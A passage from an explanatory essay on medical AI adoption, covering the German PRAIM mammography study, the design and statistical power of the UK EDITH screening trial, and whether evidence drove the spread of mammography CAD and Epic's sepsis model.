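PRAIM, a German study, covered more sites but used a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists could decide for each examination whether to use the AI. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. They may have chosen AI for different kinds of mammograms, and adjustment can only correct for differences the researchers know about. Even so, the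 gain is about the same as in MASAI's first results, which came from another product in another country, so it is harder to attribute both to the peculiarities of one region or study design.

### Britain runs its own trial

The UK government announced a trial called EDITH in February 2025. The government's press release, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, stresses that AI would let one specialist do work that now takes two. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would cost £11 million and was expected to start that April, but the trial's entry in a public register lists May 2026 as the date for enrolling the first women (ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025)).

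EDITH plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day falls at random into one of three groups:

- Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads it, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
- AI reads it first, and then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

The researchers will count AI as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They chose the first figure to match the gain in MASAI. The Swedish results have therefore shaped this British trial, but they have not persuaded the NHS to adopt AI at once.

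The design addresses MASAI's main weakness. The trial will test five AI products, with each centre randomly assigned one of them. Near the end, the researchers will also run the competing products on stored mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine. The results would be more useful to a buyer than those of any earlier study described here.

EDITH will still not show whether AI helps at each centre. With 22,000 women per centre, each of the three groups would have about 7,300. If two human readers found 8 cancers per 1,000 women and the AI groups found 9, a typical centre would find about 59 cancers in the group without AI and 66 in each group with it. Chance could easily create or hide a difference that small. Even combining results from the six centres using a single product would give only about a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant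 gain. The test on stored mammograms is therefore essential, though it measures only the software's accuracy, not how readers use it.

Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and full results on interval cancers will take several more years. Companies will probably have released new versions by then.

### Did evidence lead or follow?

The Epic model and CAD were already in hundreds of hospitals or clinics when the first large independent studies appeared, and both were still common years after those studies found disappointing results. Research was also slow. Lehman's data ended in 2009, but the results weren't published until 2015. By then, clinics had used CAD for years and had built their routines around it.

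Payment is a plausible reason why CAD spread, because its use grew quickly once Medicare paid for it. The Epic model probably spread because it came with software the hospitals already had. Payment can't explain its spread, since no insurer paid hospitals a fee for each sepsis alert. Neither explanation is certain. Clinics may have bought CAD mainly because they feared missing cancers, and hospitals had strong reasons to want a sepsis warning from any supplier, since guidelines recommend screening for sepsis.

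Disappointing results may also have had effects that don't appear in the usage figures. Without the Michigan study, more hospitals might have installed the first Epic model, though nobody can observe how many, and Epic might have improved it less. After the criticism, the clearest changes were to the model and the advice that came with it. Epic could change its model for all its customers, but each hospital had to decide whether to switch off the old version or install the new one.

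In European mammography, evidence has played a larger part. The British committee held back when studies were weak, and Sweden and Germany collected evidence from women who were already being screened. Evidence may matter more there because a national or regional programme buys for many clinics at once, keeps records of later cancers and gains nothing from paying for a useless test. But Denmark had much the same advantages and introduced AI before any randomised results were available. The new AI also performs better than CAD did, so its spread would look similar whether programmes were following the evidence or simply wanted to save radiologists' time.

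Two cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly when researchers know both cases so well because the early tools disappointed. A product that failed at its second hospital and never reached the market would be a better example of evidence preventing adoption, but it would have left no sales to study and perhaps no published paper.
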